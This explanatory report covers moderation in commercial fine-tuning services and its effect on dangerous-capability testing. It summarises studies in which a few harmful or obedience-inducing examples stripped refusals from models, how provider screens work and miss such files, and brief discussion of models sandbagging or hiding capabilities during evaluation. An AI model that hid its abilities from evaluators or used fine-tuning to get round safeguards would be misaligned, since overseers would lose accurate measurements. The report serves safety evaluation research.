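# Training-data moderation in commercial fine-tuning services and its effect on testing AI models for hazardous capabilities

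## Background: fine-tuning services, safety training and capability elicitation

Fine-tuning trains an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output). Several companies sell this as a service. Customers upload examples and can use the tuned model, but they never receive its weights. Most customers want ordinary things, such as a house style or a reliable way of sorting support tickets, but a customer could also upload examples that undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Providers therefore run an automated check on the dataset before training starts (the training-data screen) and may run an automated safety test on the tuned model before the customer can use it (the tuned-model check).

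These checks also hinder people who want to prevent harm. Governments, research institutes and developers test models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to give a novice real help with a biological weapon or to carry out a cyberattack. One way to find out the most a model can do is to train it on such tasks. Outside evaluators, who don't work for the model's developer, may be able to do this only through the same commercial service, which applies the same checks to their training data.

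### How fine-tuning works

To use a harmless example, suppose baking bread were a hazardous skill and developers trained their models to refuse questions about it.

In supervised fine-tuning the training file holds pairs, each made up of a prompt and the answer the trainer wants. One pair might be the question "Why is my loaf so dense?" and a baker's explanation of proofing times. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the prompt and the answer so far. The training code looks up the probability of the token that does come next in the file. The loss for one pair is

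$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer and $\theta$ stands for the weights. A token with probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6. The sum usually runs over the answer only, so the model learns to produce answers and not questions.

The code then works out which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a little that way using the update rule $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. It repeats this for each batch of pairs. A full pass through the file is an epoch, and after too many epochs the model starts to memorise the file instead of learning anything general from it. The formula doesn't take into account whether an answer is true or safe, so the procedure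 is the same for a file of recipes as for a file of refusals.

Many trainers leave the original weights unchanged and train a low-rank adapter. For a weight matrix $W$ of size $d \times k$, they learn two matrices, $B$ ($d \times r$) and $A$ ($r \times k$), with $r$ much smaller than $d$ or $k$, and run the model with $W + BA$ in place of $W$. The adapter has far fewer numbers to train and store than the full model, so fine-tuning costs less.

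The training files can be small. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 examples, reports improvements with 50 to 100, and suggests starting with 50 good ones.

Reinforcement fine-tuning does not require example answers. The customer supplies prompts and a grader, a program that gives each response a numerical score. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that the platform samples several responses to each prompt, grades them, updates the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely, and repeats the process. OpenAI warns that if the model never succeeds at a task, this training cannot raise its success rate above zero, because there is no good response to reinforce. The same would hold for a model that could do the task but refused every time, because its responses would also all score zero.

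### What the customer controls

The customer chooses the base model, the training file, the method and settings such as the number of epochs. With reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer also writes the grader. OpenAI saves a copy of the model at the end of each of the last three epochs, so a customer whose model has begun to memorise the training data can go back to an earlier copy. The provider controls the weights, the training code and the checks.

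Commercial fine-tuning services give researchers less access than they would have with the model's weights, and the difference matters for testing. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts the kinds of access that evaluators might receive by depth. It puts "unfiltered fine-tuning", the ability to train on custom data, at the middle level, called grey-box access, and training with a custom loss function at the deepest level, called white-box access. Its table has no separate entry for commercial services, which allow training on custom data but filter it.

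OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service. According to its retirement schedule, *Deprecations*, on May 7, 2026 the service closed to organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. Those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days lost access to training on July 2, and the remaining customers will lose it on January 6, 2027. The only model open to reinforcement fine-tuning, o4-mini, is due to shut down on October 23, 2026. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. The company's documentation is still a useful guide to how such a service works. OpenAI's own platform was also never the only way to fine-tune its models. Charnock and colleagues mention the fine-tuning of GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure cloud.

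### Why a refusal hides a capability without removing it

In safety training, a developer teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, using broadly the methods just described. The developer can pair harmful requests with polite refusals, or use a grader that rewards refusing. In the baking example, the model would see many questions about dough, each followed by some version of "I can't help with that", until a refusal became the most likely continuation of any such question.

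Teaching the model to refuse changes what it does when someone asks about bread. It does not delete what the model learned about yeast in its original training, and much of that knowledge also supports answers about beer or biology that the developer wants to keep. A developer who wants to keep the knowledge out can try a separate measure, such as filtering the original training data.

Developers plan their own tests on the understanding that refusal training does not remove a model's capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for tracking severe risks, testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, even if OpenAI has to make a separate variant. A version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse is called a helpful-only model, and some outside evaluators get to use one. In a post about outside cyber testing, OpenAI (2026)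 likewise says that some evaluations run with safeguards deliberately lowered to measure underlying capability.

### Elicitation, and three reasons for a low score

A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show under ordinary prompting. Elicitation is the effort to get the best performance a model is capable of on a task. It includes careful prompting, better tools, more attempts and fine-tuning.

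The gap between ordinary and elicited performance can be very large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how GPT-4 Turbo performed on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark in which the model has to find and exploit software vulnerabilities. In the first published tests, it exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the model a better scaffold, the surrounding software that supplies tools and feeds back results. Without any retraining, the model reached 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. This gain came from tooling, so it isn't direct evidence about fine-tuning, but it shows that a first score can greatly understate what a model can do.

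A low score has at least three possible causes, and fine-tuning bears on each differently.

The model may score low because it refuses to answer. Fine-tuning it on a modest file of answered baking questions can be enough to stop the refusals, and its score may then jump even though it has learned nothing new about bread. Evaluators can also avoid refusals without doing any training themselves by using a helpful-only model.

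A model may score poorly on a test because it has not learned the task format. Suppose the test calls for an hour-by-hour baking schedule in a fixed layout, or has the model run an oven through typed commands. The model might instead write an essay about sourdough, or stop halfway and suggest that the user finish the job. It would then score close to zero on a subject it knows well. A clearer prompt or a few dozen worked examples can sometimes fix this, but removing refusals does not, so a helpful-only model is an incomplete substitute for fine-tuning.

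The model may instead lack the knowledge, and produce a perfectly laid-out schedule with badly wrong temperatures. Supervised fine-tuning then helps only to the extent that the training file supplies the missing knowledge, so the new score reflects the file as well as the model. Whether that is a fair measurement depends on the assumed attacker. If a misuser could put together the same file and train on it, the tuned model is the right one to test, but if only a handful of specialists could write the answers, the result overstates what the model would add for anyone else.

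In practice, a vague answer can be a partial refusal or plain ignorance, and an evaluator often has to read the transcripts to guess which. A model may also underperform on purpose because it recognises a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Barnett and Thiergart note proposals to counter sandbagging by fine-tuning, and think they might work where humans can supply training data, as with known software vulnerabilities. Reinforcement training can fail if a model recognises the elicitation attempt and conceals its abilities by never sampling a good response, because the grader then has nothing to reward. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) examines this case.

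### Why the tests look for an upper bound

Dangerous-capability tests help developers decide whether to release a model and with what safeguards. The serious mistake is to conclude that a model lacks an ability when the tester only failed to bring it out. OpenAI's evaluations therefore aim to approximate the full capability that an adversary could extract from the model. *Exploration Hacking* similarly argues for training because developers can make a stronger case that a model is safe if a dangerous capability does not appear even after reinforcement learning.

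Strictly speaking, no test establishes such a bound. Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that success on a test proves a model has an ability but failure proves very little, because there is no principled way to tell whether anyone has elicited its best performance. OpenAI partly agrees, treating any one round of elicitation as a lower bound. Charnock and colleagues, however, say that fine-tuning on custom data gives "a more reliable upper-bound on capability estimates".

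An evaluator who fails to elicit a hazardous capability with prompts, tools and training has ruled out much more than one who tried prompts alone, though a better attempt might still succeed. For misuse, evaluators only need to rule out what an attacker could elicit. Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that evaluations could assess misuse if evaluators were reliably better than attackers at eliciting capabilities, and they name fine-tuning for dangerous capabilities as one advantage evaluators might have. They doubt that evaluations at the time met this condition. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) similarly concludes that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

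OpenAI's 2025 policy leans towards treating fine-tuning as unnecessary when testing a closed model that the public can only prompt. It adjusts the testing effort to the access OpenAI expects attackers to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if the company intends to release the weights. (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company is rewriting the policy, so the 2025 text may soon no longer describe its practice.) The 2025 approach seems right for a model that outsiders can neither train nor steal, apart from the problem of sandbagging. But a fine-tuning service lets customers train the model, with the provider's checks as the main restraint, and OpenAI lists opening fine-tuning among the changes that can call for a new assessment. A thief with the weights could also train the model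 on any data, and Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that AI companies were far from secure against determined states.

### The evaluator's training file

Suppose an evaluator has a test of 100 questions about sourdough and wants the model's best score. Training on those 100 questions with their answers would be useless, because the model could recite them. Training on poetry would not teach the model the layout of the answers or the habit of answering questions about bread. The evaluator needs training questions about rye, flatbread and pizza dough, at the same level and in the same format as the test, with no test question or close paraphrase among them. Memorised answers then cannot explain a rise in the sourdough score. OpenAI similarly advises its ordinary customers to set some data aside before training and to keep the training data and the set-aside data about equally varied.

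The approach is limited to what its examples cover. Barnett and Thiergart point out that there are no examples to train on for a kind of attack nobody has thought of yet.

A misuser who wants a willing baking assistant would collect realistic questions about bread, write full and correct answers and leave out every refusal. The result could match the evaluator's file line for line. The two people differ in who they are and what they will do with the tuned model, but the file contains no information about either. The evaluator could make the file look more innocent by writing vaguer answers or moving to a neighbouring subject such as cake, but either change would make the training less like the test and the final score less informative.

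It would also be reasonable for a provider to hesitate over a file from an honest evaluator. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators' custom datasets could aid misuse if stored badly or leaked, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly cautions about sharing methods that draw more dangerous capabilities out of a system. The tests can go wrong too. In its post on outside cyber testing, OpenAI disclosed that two testing partners had found incidents in which a model acted outside the test's intended boundaries. A safety check produces a false positive when it wrongly flags a legitimate example, file or model. Rejecting the evaluator's baking file is therefore a false positive and rejecting the misuser's is not, although a screen that reads only the files could not treat them differently.

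## Controlled experiments on how little training data removes refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main commercial models, with ten training examples costing less than $0.20 (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023). They used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and ran the same experiment on Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. Both models are long out of date and OpenAI has changed its checks since, so the figures don't describe what a customer could do today, but later studies reuse the design and the test questions.

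The team put together 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that received a 5. None of the test requests appeared in the harmful training files, so a tuned model could not get a high harmfulness rate by reciting its training data.

Some of the training files contained 10, 50 or 100 harmful requests, each with a full answer. Another file held ten hand-written conversations that had no harmful content but cast the model as a completely obedient assistant. The rest were ordinary public datasets that developers use to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly each contain more than 14,000 everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images.

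| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, harmfulness rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience-inducing examples | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (ordinary) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
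| Dolly (ordinary) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (ordinary) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own system prompt, which the team used when testing the model before and after training. The team trained for five epochs on the harmful files, ten on the obedience-inducing file and one on the ordinary datasets.

Increasing the number of harmful training examples from 10 to 100 made little difference to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama needed more than 10 for the full effect, but training on just 10, with only five weight updates, raised its share of harmful answers from almost zero to half.

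The 87.3% obedience result applies to a model that still receives the obedient persona in its standing instructions, as it did in the test. The untuned models scored 0% under the same instructions, so the training did make the difference. The number of epochs mattered here too, since GPT-3.5 Turbo reached only 7.3% after three epochs.

As far as the team could tell, none of this triggered OpenAI's training-data screen. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI concluded in a policy brief on the work that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones (Stanford HAI, 2024).

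### GPT-4 and the changes to OpenAI's service

GPT-4, OpenAI's stronger model, was no better at keeping its refusals after fine-tuning. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, trained it on 340 harmful examples and tested it on 59 other prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of service. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common method of safety training.) The number of prompts that got harmful answers rose from 4 (6.8%) to 56 (94.9%). The four that the original GPT-4 answered were mild, such as requests for tax advice and for an email promoting payday loans. Training on about 30 examples worked nearly as well, though more of the answers then included a warning.

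The effect was weaker on requests unlike the training data. The tuned model directly answered 10 of 16 harder prompts. It initially refused the other six, but answered them after the researchers prompted it over several turns of conversation. The same approach did not work on the original GPT-4.

Zhan and colleagues ran their experiment in collaboration with OpenAI, which responded by filtering some harmful prompts, but their training file still passed when they tried again. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (2023), published a month later, reports that the screen for GPT-4 blocked harmful files but let ordinary ones through, and that training on the ordinary files raised the model's mean harmfulness score from 1.07 to 4.6 out of 5. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) reproduce a training log in which the service also tests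 the tuned model against OpenAI's usage policies before enabling it. A customer who repeated Zhan and colleagues' experiment in 2025 would therefore have faced more checks than they did.

### Replications on newer models

The largest recent replications use open-weight models, which can be fine-tuned without any checks by a provider. They can test whether newer safety training is harder to remove, but not whether a commercial service would let a customer remove it.

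In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open-weight models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families, including five that other researchers had hardened. They used nine methods, most of them forms of fine-tuning. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied, gave specifics and sounded convincing. For each model and method, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one method, and the unhardened models with 7 to 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

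These are worst cases, for an attacker who has the weights and can make 40 attempts. The models' starting scores also varied. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 before the attack, so the attack added only 0.26 to its final score of 0.90.

The 21 models are small by current standards, so Hossain and colleagues also trained two larger ones on 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93. The larger models were no more resistant than the 8-billion-weight models from the same families, which scored 0.81 and 0.83.

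Microsoft (2026) reports that training on just one fairly mild prompt made gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, more permissive in every category of SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests on 44 subjects. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's study covered fifteen models with 7 to 20 billion weights each.

Developers have tried to build models whose refusals survive retraining, with little success. Hossain and colleagues tested seven such defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while leaving the model useful. One defence did well when the attacker was limited to 64 training steps and a file with only 2% harmful examples. After the team tuned the defence's settings, Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score under this attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. The same defence was largely ineffective against the full-strength attack. For now, a company that sells fine-tuning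 can't rely on defences built into the model, which leaves the checks before, during and after training.

### Safety loss from ordinary data

In the 2023 experiment, fine-tuning on ordinary datasets raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from about 5% to between 24% and 32%, even though the datasets contained nothing that a screen for harmful content should catch. Rejecting such files would mean rejecting ordinary customers. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) makes the same point about filters in general, which can remove openly harmful examples but miss harmless-looking ones that weaken safety. A test of the tuned model could detect the damage regardless of what was in the file.

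Newer models show the effect too. In the baseline results of *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples* (2026), plain fine-tuning on ordinary data reduced the safety score of gpt-oss-20b (higher is safer) from 99.6 to 66.9 on one set of harmful requests and from 85.5 to 22.1 on SORRY-Bench. Harmful data usually reduces safety more. In the *TamperBench* experiments, where a higher score is less safe, Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after training on ordinary data and 0.85 after training on harmful data.

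The size of the loss depends heavily on the model and the data. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, trained two models on three everyday tasks and measured how often they then complied with harmful requests. Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4% after training on summaries of conversations, 15.4% after database queries and 3.3% after school mathematics. Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT started at 1.8% and never went above 2.9%. Training settings also had an effect in the 2023 study, where higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss worse.

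Fraser and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning weakens refusals because of the content of the data or because of retraining itself. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equally large part of Alpaca, and compliance with the requests in SORRY-Bench rose substantially every time. (The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions, which would have had less safety training to lose.) They then kept the questions but replaced the human-written answers with Llama's own. Training Llama on these answers reduced its safety far less, and after one epoch on the Dolly questions it was slightly safer than before. The unfamiliar content or style of the answers therefore seems to weaken refusals, rather than the training process itself.

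The same team got the opposite result from OpenAI's service, where GPT-4o-mini complied with fewer harmful requests after training on Dolly or Alpaca. The researchers suspect that OpenAI applies an extra safety measure during training or when the tuned model answers, but they could not observe it. OpenAI may, for example, mix refusals into the customer's data. In the 2023 study, adding 100 refusal examples to the 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding 250 to 1,000 refusal examples to Alpaca lowered the rate from 31.8% to around 20%, still well above that of the untuned model.

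The improvement in GPT-4o-mini was also incomplete. After fine-tuning, some of its answers to requests for hate speech were more toxic than anything Fraser and colleagues had seen from the untuned version.

### Refusals and knowledge

The ten training examples included none of the test requests, so the tuned models must have drawn their answers from what they already knew, or made something up. The training answers in the GPT-4 experiment were also an unlikely source of expertise, because a weaker model had written them. GPT-4's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell from 0.820 to 0.813, and its scores on the other general tests also changed little.

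These results don't show that the answers were good, because an answer can get a high harmfulness score by being willing and detailed even if it is wrong. In a mild example from Fraser and colleagues, a tuned Llama model was asked for insults to use on a relative and produced a vague remark about the economy, but the automatic grader counted the request as fulfilled. Hossain and colleagues found a more serious case. When they looked for the highest harmfulness score without regard to general ability, training cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. The tuned model scored high on harmfulness but had lost much of the competence that would make its help useful, so the team limited how much general ability a model could lose in its main results.

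If an outside evaluator trains a model carelessly, the training can remove the refusals but also damage the capability the evaluator wants to measure. The resulting low score would make the model look less dangerous than it is.

The experiments also did not measure how often people misuse tuned models. The researchers graded the models' output in a laboratory. They did not give the models to anyone with a harmful aim or look for customers who had removed refusals in the same way. The experiments show that a little training data is enough to remove refusals, including on subjects the data never mentioned.

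### Why a handful of examples is enough

Fine-tuning on ten examples can undo safety training that used thousands or millions. The leading explanation, from Qi, Panda and colleagues, is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

Suppose again that baking is the forbidden subject. If a reply to a question about bread opens with "I can't", the rest will almost certainly be a refusal, and if it opens with "First, mix", the rest will be a recipe. The probability of a whole recipe $h$ in response to a request $x$ is a product:

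$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x) \times p(h_2, \dots, h_T \mid x, h_1)$$

Safety training can push this close to zero by making the opening token $h_1$ very unlikely, without changing the second factor. The model then looks safe in ordinary use, but it is as likely as before to give the recipe once its response starts with $h_1$.

To see whether real models work this way, the researchers took harmful requests with harmful answers and compared a safety-trained model with its base version, the model before safety training. At each position $k$ in the answer $y$ they computed

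$$D_k = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{safe}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k}) \,\big\|\, p_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

which measures how much the two models differ in their predictions of the next token, and is zero when they agree. For both Llama 2 and Gemma, the difference was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that.

The opening of a reply also strongly influenced the rest of it. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of the harmful requests. When the researchers started its replies with a short refusal, the rate fell to as little as 2.1%. The safety-trained version went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases when the researchers started its replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

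Fine-tuning on harmful examples changes the model's predictions most at these first tokens, because the loss is concentrated there. Improbable tokens add the most to the loss, and a safety-trained model assigns a very low probability to the opening of a compliant answer but fairly ordinary probabilities to the rest. In this experiment, fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the harmful-answer rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

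The best evidence for the account is an intervention. If the early tokens matter so much, then protecting them during training should preserve the refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues changed the training procedure so that it multiplies each token's contribution to the update by a weight

$$w_t = 2\,\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t), \qquad \Delta_t = \log p_{\text{safe}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

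where $p_{\text{safe}}$ is the model before fine-tuning, $p_\theta$ is the model in training and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. At the start the two models are identical, so $\Delta_t = 0$ and the weight is 1. As training makes a token more likely, the weight shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. The researchers set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. Once a token has become ten times as likely as before, its weight is about 0.02 if it is among the second to fifth tokens, but still about 0.89 if it comes later.

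With this change, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time after training on the 100 harmful examples, instead of 88.9%, and 8.1% of the time after training on the obedience-inducing file, instead of 79.5%. The model still learned ordinary tasks, though its accuracy at school mathematics after training was 37.4%, against 41.7% with the normal procedure. A fine-tuning service could use such a method because it controls the training code, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

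Researchers have proposed explanations for why safety training mainly affects the start of a response. Qi, Panda and colleagues point out that people who write training examples don't naturally write answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, so the model is never trained to stop partway through. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the pattern to the training signal, which is concentrated in the early positions and fades later. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically, showing that if the first update leaves the later predictions close to the base model's, the following updates to those predictions are also weak.

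But safety training does not have to be shallow. The staged training schedule in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) increased the average suppression of unsafe tokens deep inside an answer, at positions 20 to 100, from 3.3 to 9.0 across three models.

Extending safety training beyond the first few tokens may not be enough to stop fine-tuning from removing refusals, though, which is a problem for the few-tokens account. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued in 2.8% of cases, compared with 42.1% for the original. It also lost less safety when they trained it on ordinary data. But it remained vulnerable to training on harmful examples, although this often worked less well than on the original. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) also cites an attack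 that gets past protections limited to the start of the response.

The direct measurements also come from small 2023 and 2024 models that answer without reasoning first. It is less clear what "the first few tokens" would mean for a model that reasons at length before answering. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and finds it consistent with the shallow account in selected models and settings, but rejects the stronger conclusion that safety is only a filter added on top.

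Other explanations compete with this one, or perhaps describe the same thing in different terms. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* lists several, including the idea that safety depends on a small share of the weights and the idea that a model tends to revert towards what it learned in its much larger original training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats the loss of safety after training on mathematics, sentiment and programming data as catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. The experiment in which Llama trained on its own answers doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Every token in those answers was already probable, so training had little to change in the opening tokens or in later ones.

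When harmful fine-tuning stops a model from refusing, much of its safety training seems to survive unused rather than being overwritten. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) examines a direction in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt) that makes the model refuse when researchers add it. Adding the direction still caused refusals after harmful fine-tuning, and the effect was only slightly weaker with more training examples. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds internal signs that models without such fine-tuning detect harmful content deep into an answer, even while they continue writing it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work in which researchers quickly restored the refusals of maliciously tuned models.

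## What providers say they check before and after training

OpenAI and Microsoft both say they screen the training data and test the tuned model. Amazon describes automated tests of the training data for Anthropic's models, and Google's tuning guide describes no safety check. These company accounts are good evidence of which checks exist and what a customer sees when one fails, but much weaker evidence of how many harmful files get through.

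### One job through OpenAI's service

OpenAI starts its automated screening of training data when a customer starts a training job with a file, not when the customer uploads it. Suppose an evaluator uploads a file of 300 laboratory virology questions with full answers, one example per line, to train GPT-4.1. The platform soon marks the file "processed", but this status doesn't mean the content is acceptable. Larger files take longer to screen, and a file that has passed can be used in later jobs without delay.

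OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning requires a test set of up to 1,000 examples alongside the training set, and OpenAI screens both. An evaluator who uses this method can keep her real test questions out of the screening only by uploading a substitute test set and running the real test herself afterwards.

If the file fails, the job stops with an error message. A customer quoted the message in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum. The message gives two possible reasons: the file contains "too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or it attempts to create model outputs that violate them. The customer doesn't learn which reason applied, how many examples were too many, or which lines caused the failure.

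The words "too many" imply that OpenAI tolerates some flagged examples. This helps a customer whose support emails include a few angry ones. It probably does little for the evaluator, because her 300 virology questions are similar, so a classifier that flags one is likely to flag many. Tolerance also creates a risk, as Hossain and colleagues showed by attacking Qwen3-8B with only 2% harmful examples.

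The second reason concerns what the file would teach the model. It could apply to a file like the ten harmless-looking conversations used in the 2023 experiments to make a model obedient. OpenAI doesn't explain how it judges what a file would teach.

Moderation is more lenient for images. According to OpenAI's *Vision fine-tuning*, the platform excludes any image that contains people, faces, children or CAPTCHAs and trains on the rest instead of rejecting the whole job.

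If the evaluator's file passes, training begins and she can follow it in an event log. In February 2026 a customer training GPT-4.1 mini posted such a log in the forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:31:07 | Job created; validation of the files begins |
| 15:31:14 | Files validated; job joins the queue |
| 15:31:17 | Training starts |
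| 16:18:34 | Two checkpoints and the tuned model created; evaluation against usage policies begins |
| 16:29:37 | Second attempt at the evaluation, after an internal error |
| 16:59:38 | Third attempt, after another internal error |

The log has no separate line for the content screen. If the screen ran during validation, it took at most seven seconds, though the customer may have used a file that had already passed.

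The tuned model exists before the second check begins, but the customer normally has to wait for the result. If all goes well, the customer then receives another message that the model "is now enabled for sampling" (getting output from the model), as one customer reported in *Fine-tune snapshots still missing sampling permissions after finishing training*. In the February case, the evaluation kept crashing and the job ended as failed, without any finding against the model.

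### How the tuned-model check decides

OpenAI assesses the tuned model in 13 safety categories, each with its own pass threshold. It blocks the model if too many of the evaluated examples in a category fail. In effect, the model is blocked when

$$\frac{f_c}{n_c} > \tau_c \quad \text{for at least one category } c$$

where $n_c$ is the number of evaluated examples in the category, $f_c$ is the number that fail and $\tau_c$ is the threshold. OpenAI publishes none of these numbers.

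Requiring models to pass every category makes false positives more likely. If each of the 13 tests wrongly failed 1% of acceptable models, and the errors were independent, $1 - 0.99^{13}$, or about 12%, of acceptable models would fail at least one test. Real errors probably overlap, which would lower the figure.

The check appears in the February log as refusals_v3, and customers in another thread, *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, saw errors from separate runs for hate, illicit and sexual content. The name suggests that OpenAI sends the tuned model harmful requests and counts how often it fails to refuse. OpenAI's guide doesn't describe the method, so this is a guess, although a forum member who replied to the February customer assumed the same. If the guess is right, the more successfully an evaluator trains a model to stop refusing, the more likely the model is to fail the check.

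Training on virology alone could also make the model fail in unrelated categories, because the loss of refusals can spread to other subjects. The evaluator might receive a message that her model failed for hate or violence, then search her file and find nothing that explains it.

OpenAI tells customers which categories their model failed and advises them to use this to decide what to retrain. For ideas about additional training data, it points them to its Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. This is sensible advice for a shop whose sales chatbot has become abusive, but an evaluator who followed it would teach the model to refuse again and hide the capability she wanted to measure. Ordinary customers may also find the advice hard to follow, because the forum member in the February thread warned that the first screen can reject a file for containing harmful requests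 paired with refusals.

The documents are also inconsistent about where to find the results. The guide directs customers to events of the type "moderation_checks", but OpenAI's *List fine-tuning events*, the technical reference for the same log, lists only "message" and "metrics" as possible types.

Customers can't avoid OpenAI's normal safety screening by pausing a reinforcement fine-tuning job, because OpenAI screens the partly trained model before giving them a copy.

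Checks continue after a tuned model passes the initial ones. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) says that the company continuously runs automated safety evaluations on tuned models and monitors how customers use them. An evaluator whose model was released would ask it hundreds of hazardous questions, which could look like misuse to anyone monitoring the account.

### The screen is older than the studies

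OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo on August 22, 2023, as The Decoder's *You can now fine-tune three GPT-3.5 models, GPT-4 to follow this fall* (2023) reported that day, and screened training data from the launch. The screening therefore predates the experiments of autumn 2023, which are sometimes given as the reason for it. OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuning and API updates* describes two filters for unsafe training data: the Moderation API, a classifier that OpenAI also offers to the public, and a moderation system powered by GPT-4. OpenAI said the purpose was to preserve the model's safety features through fine-tuning.

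Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that the screening already in place could miss ten openly harmful examples. The studies may have led OpenAI to strengthen its checks. There is direct evidence of this for Zhan and colleagues' work, which OpenAI responded to by filtering some harmful prompts.

OpenAI's August 2023 announcement mentions only checks on the training data, while its GPT-4o announcement a year later mentions evaluations of tuned models. OpenAI may have added these evaluations because of the studies, but neither announcement gives a reason.

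The 2023 description is also a poor guide to the current screen. OpenAI withdrew its older text-moderation models from public use in October 2025 and scheduled GPT-4's shutdown for October 23, 2026. Its current guides describe the screen only as an "automated screening process". In August and October 2025, customers reported that files were rejected even though the public moderation tool had flagged nothing in them, so the screen evidently does more than run that tool with its usual settings.

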